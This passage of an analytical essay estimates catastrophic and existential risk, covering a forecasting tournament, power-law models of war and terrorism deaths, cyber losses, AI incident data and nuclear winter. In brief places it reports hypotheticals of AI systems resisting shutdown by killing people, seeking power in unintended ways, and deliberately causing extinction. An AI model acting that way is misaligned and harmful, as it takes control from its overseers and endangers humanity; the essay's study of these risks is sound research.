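The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without a catastrophe. For example, people might hand over decisions to automated systems one at a time until they could no longer take them back. The escalation formula omits such cases because they involve no single harm event that escalates. It therefore underestimates the existential risk from AI if gradual disempowerment is a real possibility.

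Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards can fail together. Suppose each of five safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000. But if all five rely on the same communications network, and the network goes down one time in a hundred, they fail together about one time in a hundred, and adding more safeguards that rely on that network would barely lower the risk.

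P(E given C) can also rise while the world becomes safer. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 20%, with 18 percentage points for catastrophes that the world recovers from and 2 for those it doesn't. P(E given C) is then 10%. If new precautions prevent three quarters of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the unrecoverable ones, 4.5 points and 1 point remain. Existential risk from catastrophes has halved, but P(E given C) has risen to about 18%. P(E given C) alone is therefore not enough to judge a policy.

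Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities, so their approach can expose an unsupported step without showing how likely that step is. A step that nobody has studied may still be probable. A long list of steps can also make almost any outcome look unlikely, because each extra step seems to reduce the probability, even though there may be several routes to the same outcome. The demand for evidence also applies to optimists. Institutions have made aviation and nuclear energy safer over time, but Sienicki and Sienicki deny that this record settles whether institutions will adapt to AI quickly enough.

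### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Some researchers have asked people for the missing numbers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, mainly on particular risks. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds, and those who gave persuasive reasons won money. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

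The tournament asked separately about catastrophe, defined as the cause in question killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as it reducing the population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that even extinction in this sense is very hard to reach, although it allows for a few thousand survivors.

The nuclear figures below come from the institute's own account, and the AI figures come from an account Rose Hadshar wrote with its staff. All are medians for the period up to 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure to give the implied probability of extinction if a catastrophe happens.

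| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Ranking the two technologies by the chance of catastrophe would therefore get the order of extinction risk backwards.

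The two groups also disagreed about different things on nuclear weapons and AI. On nuclear weapons, the experts' figure for catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their figure for extinction was more than seven times as high. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight, than about whether a nuclear conflict would happen. On AI, the experts' figure for catastrophe was more than five times the superforecasters', while the implied ratios of extinction to catastrophe, 25% and 18%, were fairly close. Most of that disagreement was about whether an AI catastrophe would happen at all.

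The participants' written reasons help explain why the ratios are so much lower for nuclear weapons. Many forecasters thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a large number of warheads aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and some therefore dismissed nuclear terrorism as a cause of catastrophe. Extinction seemed harder still, since a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere and spare remote islands and the Arctic. Sceptics about AI similarly argued that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing people in remote places. Others replied that it might kill people to stop them from shutting it down, or use up resources that they need to live. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters may have rated AI highest for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

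### From one detonation to extinction

These ratios all start from a catastrophe with more than 800 million dead, so none of them is the probability that a single harm event escalates. But for nuclear weapons, the tournament also asked about the use of a weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. The superforecasters put the chance of such an event by 2030 at 4%, of a nuclear catastrophe by then at 0.5%, and of nuclear extinction at 0.001%. These figures imply that one such event in eight would become a catastrophe and one catastrophe in 500 would end in extinction, so a single deadly use would have a one in 4,000 chance of ending in extinction. The nuclear experts' figures of 4.5%, 1% and 0.02% imply a chance of about one in 225, though only four of them answered the first question.

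If a nuclear weapon killed more than 1,000 people once a decade, the escalation formula would give an extinction risk of about 0.25% or 4% per century for these two values of q. Deadly nuclear use would be practically certain in both cases. The full existential risk would be higher, because these figures exclude a collapse without recovery, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

For AI, leaving out outcomes other than extinction may matter more. Hadshar lists two earlier estimates by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a probability of about 14% that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more, and 5% that this would happen and lead to an existential catastrophe, which for him includes permanent disempowerment. The second figure is more than a third of the first. That ratio is higher than in the tournament, even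 though a trillion dollars of damage is a much smaller harm than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The implied ratios also rise with time. For the superforecasters, the ratio of nuclear extinction to nuclear catastrophe goes from 0.2% for the period to 2030 to 1.9% for the period to 2100, and for AI it goes from 1% to 18%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the superforecasters expected later disasters to be much more likely to kill everyone, which counts against the hope that learning will lower q. But a forecaster may give a figure such as 0.001% only to mean "almost impossible", so ratios calculated from it can be misleadingly precise.

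### How far to trust the forecasts

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group of participants materially changed the other's views, though they had four months to argue. If the arguments had been strong enough to settle the matter, one would expect at least some change.

Forecasters also lacked a usable base rate, meaning the frequency of similar events in the past. No event has met the tournament's definition of a nuclear catastrophe, but nuclear weapons have been used in war once or twice, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count separately. One team observed that the choice of base rate could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some participants who started from zero applied the rule of three, though it gives only an upper limit on the probability.

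The choice of experts may also have influenced the results. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement. Readers also cited a separate public survey in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but that the organisers had not studied the problem closely.

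The best reciprocal scorers were less worried than the rest. Among superforecasters in the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts in the top fifth, it was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth contained only five people. Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored better mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well, and many of them already knew each other's views, so the scores may be weak evidence of their judgement about the future and a weak reason to give their forecasts more weight.

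The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be checked by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

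Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on existential risk, so the results favour neither the worried nor the unworried. But the errors about AI progress cast doubt on forecasts that assumed slow progress. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Faster progress is therefore a reason to move towards the higher figures, but it does not show how likely an AI disaster is to become total.

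In a later survey, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, a nuclear event that kills at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Ten million people are only about a thousandth of humanity, so such an event should be considerably more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Yet the superforecasters in the tournament had given the larger disaster a 1.83% chance by 2050, and the slightly different periods explain only part of the gap. If two groups of skilled forecasters can differ this much about whether a nuclear disaster will happen, their estimates of the much rarer step from disaster to extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

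## What frequent small harms reveal about rare enormous ones

The tournament's forecasters had no past extinctions and hardly any nuclear attacks to count. Another way to estimate the chance of an enormous disaster is to count smaller ones, measure how quickly their frequency falls as their size increases, and extend that pattern beyond the largest disaster on record. Seismologists and insurers do this for natural disasters. Other researchers have tried it for wars, terrorist attacks and, in 2026, cyberattacks.

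### Power laws

The death tolls of wars vary far more than people's heights, which cluster around an average, with no adult ten times as tall as another. Statisticians call a distribution like that of war deaths heavy-tailed, because very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights are as uneven as war deaths but still average 1.7 metres. One of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

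The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the share of events at least as large as x falls as a fixed power of x:

P(size ≥ x) = (m / x)^a

The number a is the tail exponent. If a is 0.5, an event 100 times larger is 100^0.5, or 10, times rarer. If a is 1.5, it is 1,000 times rarer. A low exponent therefore means enormous events are not much rarer than large ones. When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, because the rare enormous events are so large that the average keeps growing as the record gets longer. Many papers report an exponent that is larger by one, so a 1.5 in those papers is a tail exponent of 0.5.

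The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson discovered this pattern in the mid-twentieth century, when he collected figures on "deadly quarrels" of every size from murders to world wars. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, report that he needed two power laws, with a tail exponent of about 1.4 for quarrels with up to about 1,000 dead and about 0.5 for larger ones.

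Later studies with better data and methods broadly confirm his result for wars. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, analysed the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths are consistent with a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 ± 0.07. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covered two thousand years and included civil wars, civilian deaths and mass killings by dictatorships. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.67 from 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 dead.

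### From ten thousand deaths to eight billion

A war that killed 8 billion people would be 800,000 times as large as one that killed 10,000. With a tail exponent of 0.5, the frequency of wars falls with the square root of their size, so about one in 900 wars that kill at least 10,000 people would kill everyone. Clauset's fit implies that a war with at least 10,000 battle deaths begins about every four years. At that rate, a war of extinction would occur about every 3,800 years, which is a risk of about 2.6% per century.

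In *How likely is World War III?*, Clare (2022) made a more careful estimate of the same kind. He assumed that wars would keep breaking out about once every two years and used a power law from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller (explained in Clare and Martin 2022, *How bad could a war get?*). He estimated the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%.

These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest war in Clauset's record, the Second World War, had 16.6 million battle deaths, and extinction would be about 480 times larger. Over that distance, small errors in the exponent matter a great deal. Shifting it by Clauset's margin of 0.07 in either direction moves the estimate between one war in 520 and one in 3,500, and Cirillo and Taleb's exponent gives one in 8,700. Clauset's forecasts vary widely even for a war with a billion battle deaths. Nautilus reports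 a median wait of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of less than 400 years and a 5% chance of more than 11,000. A different curve might fit the known wars equally well but give lower odds of much larger ones. *How bad could a war get?* acknowledges that few analyses have compared the power law with alternatives.

A power law also has no upper limit, but a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore replace each death toll with a number that is close to the real one for every conflict on record but rises to infinity as the toll approaches the world's population. They fit a heavy-tailed curve to the new numbers and then convert the results back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 dead, scaled to the 2015 population, the estimated average toll is 37 million. This is about twice the average in the record, because the record is too short to contain the rarest and largest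 conflicts. Taken literally, the fitted curve also implies that about one in 22 wars that kill a tenth of humanity would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. But no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity, so that figure depends on the formula they chose for tolls near the limit, without any observations to support it.

The most serious problem is that the mechanism may change as wars get larger. Past wars grew because more states joined in, raised bigger armies and fought for longer. None of that would kill everyone in neutral countries on other continents. To cause extinction, a war would also need something like an engineered disease or the failure of the world's harvests. We cannot estimate how likely that is from wars fought with rifles and artillery.

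If the mechanism changes, the estimate could be too high or too low. Clare and Martin suggest that the growing difficulty of supplying armies may limit the size of wars, but they also think that humanity can now threaten its own extinction, which it could not do for most of the period the data cover. A participant in the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?* pointed out that about a third of the wars in Clauset's dataset took place before 1900, when a war as large as the Second World War was not possible.

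### The long peace: trend or chance?

Extrapolation also assumes that wars will keep occurring at their past rate. There have been few large wars between states since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. The psychologist Steven Pinker and others believe it reflects a lasting decline in violence. Clauset, Cirillo and Taleb reply that wars occur so unevenly that long quiet periods would happen by chance.

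Clauset counted the largest quarter of 95 wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly drew their sizes at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. On this model, the peace would have to last about another century to become statistically significant.

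The 62% figure is the chance that such a peace turns up somewhere in the record, which is higher than the chance that it falls in one particular period. If large wars began at random at the average rate for the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in the 64 years from 1940 would be about 15%. Clare notes that Braumoeller's constant-risk model gave only a 21% chance of going so long without a major war. These odds are slight evidence of a real change, but they exaggerate how surprising the peace is, because people chose to study this period for being peaceful.

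Cirillo and Taleb base their case on the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years, so sixty quiet years are little evidence that anything has changed. Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat objected that concluding nothing changed requires directly comparing the periods before and after the Second World War. Fagan and colleagues estimated the dates of change from the data and found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. These changes are evidence against a completely constant process. However, 1910 and 1950 lie on either side of the world wars, so the 1950 change may partly be a return to normal after an exceptionally violent period.

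The two sides also measure war differently. Pinker divides deaths by the world's population, which approximates a person's chance of being killed. Clauset objects that the population has grown so fast that dividing by it would make almost any series appear to decline, and he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. His objection matters to whether people have become more peaceful, but the share of humanity killed is the more relevant measure for extinction.

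More years of data will settle the dispute only slowly. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still looks for a turning point in the same 95 wars. It adds data on how often writers used certain words and makes the strong assumption that language and war changed at the same time.

Even a proven decline in the number of wars would not show that the largest possible war had become less likely. Clare thinks nuclear deterrence discourages leaders from starting a war between great powers by making such a war more destructive. If wars became rarer but each was more likely to escalate, the total risk could stay the same.

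### When small events are a guide to large ones

Small events are evidence about large ones only when the same process produces both. One test is whether the small event could have become the large one just through more of whatever made it harmful.

In conventional terrorism, smaller attacks do seem to indicate how likely much larger ones are. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and used the rest to estimate how likely an attack that large had been. The next largest attack killed about 500. Attacks with at least ten deaths followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.4, but two other distributions that give very large attacks lower probabilities fitted about equally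 well.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | Forecast for 2012–2021 at 400 deadly attacks a year | At 2,000 a year | At 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

All three curves imply that the attack was not an outlier. Data that stopped in 1998 gave a similar result, so a statistician could have reached the same conclusion before the attack happened. The extrapolation was also short, since the attack was less than six times as large as the next largest. One process could plausibly cover that range, because an attack that kills thousands needs much the same things as one that kills dozens, namely a committed group, a weapon and a crowded target.

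The forecasts are much less reliable, because they range from 4% to 94% depending on the curve used and the number of attacks expected. Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* on the paper, reports that critics questioned whether attacks are independent and all follow the same distribution. One of those critics, Gentry White (2013), objected to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard replied in a rejoinder (2014) that the regular pattern in the data suggests less severe attacks can yield accurate estimates for large ones. That defence is reasonable for bombs and guns, but not for a nuclear or biological attack, which would kill by means that hardly appear in the record.

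Murders and wars fail the test, because a murder needs one angry person while a war needs governments that can raise armies. Suppose someone had studied only Richardson's quarrels with up to 1,000 dead and extended their exponent of 1.4 to larger ones. They would have expected quarrels with a million dead to be about 16,000 times rarer than quarrels with a thousand. With the exponent of 0.5 that Richardson found for wars, they are about 32 times rarer. The extrapolation would have understated the frequency of the largest wars by a factor of about 500.

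Some researchers reason in the opposite direction and infer a common process from a good fit to a power law. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, by Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch, takes Richardson's pattern to imply that small and catastrophic wars do not differ fundamentally in their statistics. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* draws a similar conclusion from a power law in the armed conflict in Colombia. A good fit is some evidence of a common process within the range of the data, but it can't show that the process continues beyond the largest recorded event. Clauset also found that wars with fewer than 7,061 battle deaths depart from the power law, and he suggests that a different process may produce them.

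### Cyber losses and AI incidents

The recent work closest to these studies is on cyberattacks and computer failures. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents that hit several organisations at once, and found more than 150. Because claims do not record the full economic loss, they measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. The tail exponent was 0.74, so an incident ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The largest incident in their data was the MOVEit breach of 2023. They expect one 100 times as large about once every 206 years, with losses of around $200 billion.

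The estimate of 206 years has a standard deviation of 621 years, so it gives little more than an order of magnitude. Two curves that fall off faster fitted the claims about as well, but Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. They also assume, without showing, that small and enormous incidents follow the same distribution. An older list of cyber catastrophes raises some doubt about this. The model predicts one incident ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, the list contains nine in 28 years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on the list occurred before 2005.

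Feedback could make the largest incidents rarer than the curve predicts. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, for example, companies that heard about other victims switched off their own computers. But a failure at a shared supplier could have the opposite effect, because it could hit nearly every customer at once. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) treats such failures as stress scenarios without estimating how likely they are. The claims can therefore support a rough estimate for losses somewhat larger than those already seen, but we can learn very little from them about an attack that kills people by shutting down power and water for months. Even the $200 billion incident would be far short of a global catastrophe, and Henderson and colleagues point out that two natural disasters in the past twenty years cost more.

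The available data on AI incidents do not yet measure harm in a way that would let anyone estimate how rare far larger harms are. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates each incident's severity on ten kinds of harm, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings only as a ranking. A four is worse than a two but not necessarily twice as bad, so nobody can use the ratings to calculate how much rarer an incident 100 times worse would be. *RiskNet* (2026) finds a power-law tail across 54,386 incidents, but in the number of news reports about each one, which measures attention rather than harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of 21 language models by severity, and a pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models. Its scale has only eight grades above zero, so it can't support claims about extremely severe errors in any case.

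Severe cases are also scarce. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rates 96% of autonomous vehicle incidents as negligible or minor and only three incidents as substantial. Many harms never reach a database, so *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats the counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. If minor incidents go unreported more often than serious ones, the share of serious incidents will look larger than it is, and any exponent fitted to the reports will be too low.

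## Nuclear weapons: from one detonation to the end of civilisation

To understand how a nuclear war would kill people in countries that took no part in it, we need to examine the mechanism step by step, because a curve fitted to past wars can't show it. The steps are one detonation, a limited exchange, general war, a colder climate and failed harvests, the collapse of civilisation, a failure to recover, and extinction. Forecasters and climate modellers have studied the early steps in some detail. There is hardly any evidence about the last two, and estimates for them differ most.

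### One detonation

The chance of the first link is the least disputed number in the chain. The essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts the chance of a nuclear detonation in war at 1.31% a year. Its author is a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, and wrote it in a personal capacity. The figure comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where in January 2024 the combined forecast was a 29% chance of a detonation before 2050. Spread evenly over 26 years, that gives

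1 − (1 − 0.29)^(1/26) = 1.31%

The historical rate is almost the same, since nuclear attacks occurred in one of the 79 years from 1945 to 2023. Other researchers have reached similar figures from the same record.

One warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a large city, but the area it destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power. A typical Russian warhead is 27 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb but destroys only about nine times the area, because the blast spreads in three dimensions while a city covers only two.

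A single detonation would also have little effect on the climate. One typical warhead would send up about 0.26 million tonnes of soot, on a high estimate of how much burning cities produce, while the smallest amount in the main study of nuclear famine is 5 million tonnes. One detonation therefore threatens civilisation mainly through how governments respond.

### Whether a nuclear war could stay limited

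Those who think a nuclear war would be very hard to limit point first to how little time leaders would have to decide. Land-based missiles are in known locations and can be destroyed in a first strike, so a government that believes an attack is coming has only minutes to launch them or lose them. After a first detonation, it would have to make that decision with damaged communications and good reason to fear the worst. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, has proposed giving up land-based missiles for this reason and relying on aircraft and submarines, whose weapons need not be fired so quickly. Russia may also still operate Dead Hand, a partly automatic Cold War system that could retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

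The choice of targets adds to the danger. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who explains that the United States does not deliberately target civilians, but that its permissible targets include the enemy's leadership, command centres and war-sustaining industries as well as its nuclear forces. Some of these are in or near cities, so an attack that its planners regard as limited could look to the other side like an attempt to destroy the whole country.

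One argument that a nuclear war could stay limited is that retaliation might not be in leaders' interests. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation cannot bring back the cities already lost, and it invites further attacks. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly refused to order a nuclear strike during a war simulation, and his generals concluded that he would not order one in a real attack either. Nye argues in The Strategist that accidents might stay limited, and that a limited accidental conflict might lead governments to take steps that make a larger war less likely.

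Nye's other evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. He learned from interviews with participants 25 years later that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war deterred Kennedy, although the American arsenal was far larger than the Soviet one. Kennedy accepted a compromise that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey.

None of this evidence is strong. Gorbachev refused in an exercise, where refusing had no consequences, and another leader might have given the order. Nobody dies in a war game, so players may be more reckless or more principled than real leaders. The Cuban crisis involved real stakes, but it shows only that leaders can stop before the first detonation, and no two nuclear-armed states have ever had to stop after one.

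Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war in 1962 at between one in three and one in two, but Nye cautioned that this need not have meant unlimited war. In February 2024, Metaculus forecasters estimated that if a nuclear weapon kills someone before 2050, there is a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations in attacks by then, and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Applying the 11% to Kennedy's odds gives a rough estimate of 4% to 6% for the chance of a war with over 1,000 detonations. The 11% is probably too low for 1962, because it covers every kind of nuclear attack, including a single bomb from a small power, whereas the Cuban crisis was a confrontation between the two largest arsenals.

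Multiplying the probabilities of the first two links (1.31% × 11%) gives a yearly chance of about 0.14% for a war with more than 1,000 detonations, or one in 700. Over a century, the chance is about 13%. The forecasts could easily be several times too high or too low, but on these figures a nuclear war that large is a real possibility, though not a certainty.

### How soot cuts harvests

Even a war on that scale might kill less than a tenth of humanity directly. In one scenario, 4,400 weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and several allied countries, and the blasts kill 360 million people, about 5% of the 2010 world population used in the scenario. A nuclear war would probably reach the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe only if most of the deaths came afterwards, mainly from famine.

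Bombs on cities and industrial areas ignite buildings, fuel and vegetation over a wide area. If there is enough to burn, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain and settling remove most soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. There it absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot further. Less light reaches the ground, so the land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall decreases. Crops then ripen too late or die of cold.

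*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes a dispute between two teams over how severe the effects of a nuclear war would be. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects.

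Xia and colleagues simulated six amounts of soot in a climate model, then used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. Four of their scenarios appear below, and the first three are wars between India and Pakistan. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
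| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 1.5°C, and the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and crop calories fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. For comparison, the whole Earth was about 5°C colder than today during the last ice age. Fish catches fall less, but fishing could not replace the lost crops because it provides far less food.

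Countries outside a nuclear war can lose more food than the countries fighting it. In the scenario where a war between India and Pakistan produces 27 million tonnes of soot, the calories from crops and fish fall by less than 10% in those two countries, but by 30% to 86% in the nuclear-armed countries further north, which include the United States, Russia and China.

The last column of the table also depends heavily on how people respond. It assumes that international trade in food stops, that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If people instead shared food evenly across the world, ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The number of people without food at that level of soot could therefore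 be 2.5 billion or zero, depending on politics and transport. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared.

The study leaves out some things that would reduce the death toll, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight. It also leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would increase the toll.

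### How much soot would there be?

The teams disagree mainly about the fires. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* converts their results to a common measure, the soot that reaches the stratosphere for each kiloton exploded over a city. The figure is about 32 tonnes for Reisner's team and about 2,150 tonnes, or 68 times as much, for another team led by Owen Toon, one of Xia's co-authors.

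How many detonations it would take to cause a global food shortage depends heavily on this figure. The essay estimates that the world could still feed everyone with up to about 84 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere if it adapted well. Assuming an average weapon of 121 kilotons, 324 detonations over cities would produce that much soot on Toon's figure, so a regional war could starve people everywhere. On Reisner's figure it would take about 22,000 detonations, which is more than all the warheads in existence, so even using all of them would not push the food supply below what everyone needs.

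Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provide some direct evidence that smoke high in the atmosphere behaves as the models predict. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, and it circled the world for months. But the fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest scenario in the table, and they provide little evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

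The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered, is the most authoritative review of the subject. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how many people would die. It found that uncertainty builds up along the whole causal chain and is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the human response. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and layouts have changed. Blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires later. Nobody knows how well firefighters could work after an attack. There is also major uncertainty about how much soot the rain would wash out.

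The committee also criticised the war scenarios that earlier researchers had used. Many had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stocks. Some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee's own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The committee also asked for a realistic mix of urban and other targets, whereas in the scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, all 4,400 weapons hit cities. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the message at the launch was to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes".

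These criticisms are a good reason to treat the figure of 5 billion deaths as a worst case. But they don't show that Reisner's team is right, because the committee left the dispute about soot open and called for systematic comparisons between models. Its remit also excluded radioactive fallout, so its review doesn't cover all the harm a nuclear war would do.

### Whether anyone would survive

Even a famine that killed most people would fall far short of extinction. If 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the worst scenario starved, and the blasts killed another 360 million, about a billion would still be alive after two years. Some of them might die later, but extinction would require some further process that reached almost everyone.

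Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, looked for such a process with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an artificial intelligence could deliberately kill everyone, and nuclear weapons were one of the means they examined. Vermeer reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. People are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the weapons hit the places with the most to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

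The team's conclusion about nuclear weapons is more credible because it judged that other threats, such as engineered diseases and some very powerful greenhouse gases, could in principle cause extinction. The comparison with the asteroid is weaker than the other reasons because it doesn't show how much ash humanity could survive. Vermeer says "most likely", so he does not claim to have proved extinction impossible.

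Past nuclear tests support the team's finding about radiation. Governments had exploded about 500 megatons above ground by 1971, including about 340 in 1961 and 1962. The fallout did serious harm near the test sites, but average exposure worldwide stayed far below natural background radiation. A war would be worse because many weapons would explode over inhabited land within days, and it would probably increase cancers and birth defects. But radiation levels would have to be enormously higher to kill people on every continent.

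Several researchers who study nuclear winter do not expect it to cause extinction either. Luke Oman, a climate modeller, guessed that the chance of extinction was between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 if 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere. He worked on the models that produced some of the most severe forecasts, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effects on the climate. His figures are still guesses, and survival would depend on food and social order as well as the climate.

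Sharing food unequally makes extinction less likely. With 150 million tonnes of soot, an equal share of the world's food would be about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day, less than a body at rest uses, so everyone would slowly starve. In practice, some countries would have far more food than others. Australian wheat could do well in cooler weather, and the models of Xia and colleagues imply that Australia's main crops and fisheries would produce 24% more than normal in the second year, even in the worst scenario. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Refugees would put both countries under pressure, but for everyone there to die, something else would have to cut off their food supply.

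### Collapse and recovery

Civilisation could end even if a billion people survived a nuclear war. The war could destroy governments, ports and financial centres. The electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions could damage power grids over large areas, and farms that depend on imported fuel and fertiliser would fail even where the weather stayed mild. Countries the war had spared might fight over food.

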